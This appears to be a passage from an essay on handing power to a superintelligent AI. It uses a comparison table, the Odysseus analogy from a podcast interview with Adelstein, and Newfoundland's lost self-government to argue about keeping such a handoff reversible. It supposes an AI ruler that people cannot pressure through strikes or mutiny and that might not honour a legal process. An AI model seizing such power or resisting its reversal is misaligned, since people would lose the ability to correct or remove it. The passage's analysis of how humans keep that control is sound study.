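| Institutions for disabled people | Very little | Their own campaigns, parents, lawyers and courts |
| A superintelligent AI | Perhaps nothing | A legal process, if the AI honoured it |

If machines did the work and the fighting, a strike or a mutiny would not harm an AI ruler. People would then be most like the severely disabled residents of institutions, who had little to bargain with. But people ruled by AI would have no equivalent of the parents and judges outside the institutions who could help those residents.

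In the podcast interview, Adelstein discussed whether people should keep the ability to reverse a handoff or "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The comparison supports reversibility more than it first appears to, because Odysseus had his sailors tie him up for only one stretch of sea and they untied him afterwards.

A legal right to take power back might not be enough either. Newfoundlanders had been promised a return to self-government, but they had no legislature left to request it. For a handoff to stay reversible, people would need elected bodies that still met, officials who still knew how to govern, and enough physical control over the machines to enforce a decision to stop. Under those conditions an AI would govern only as long as people approved, as a minister does, and people would not yet have handed over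 much power.
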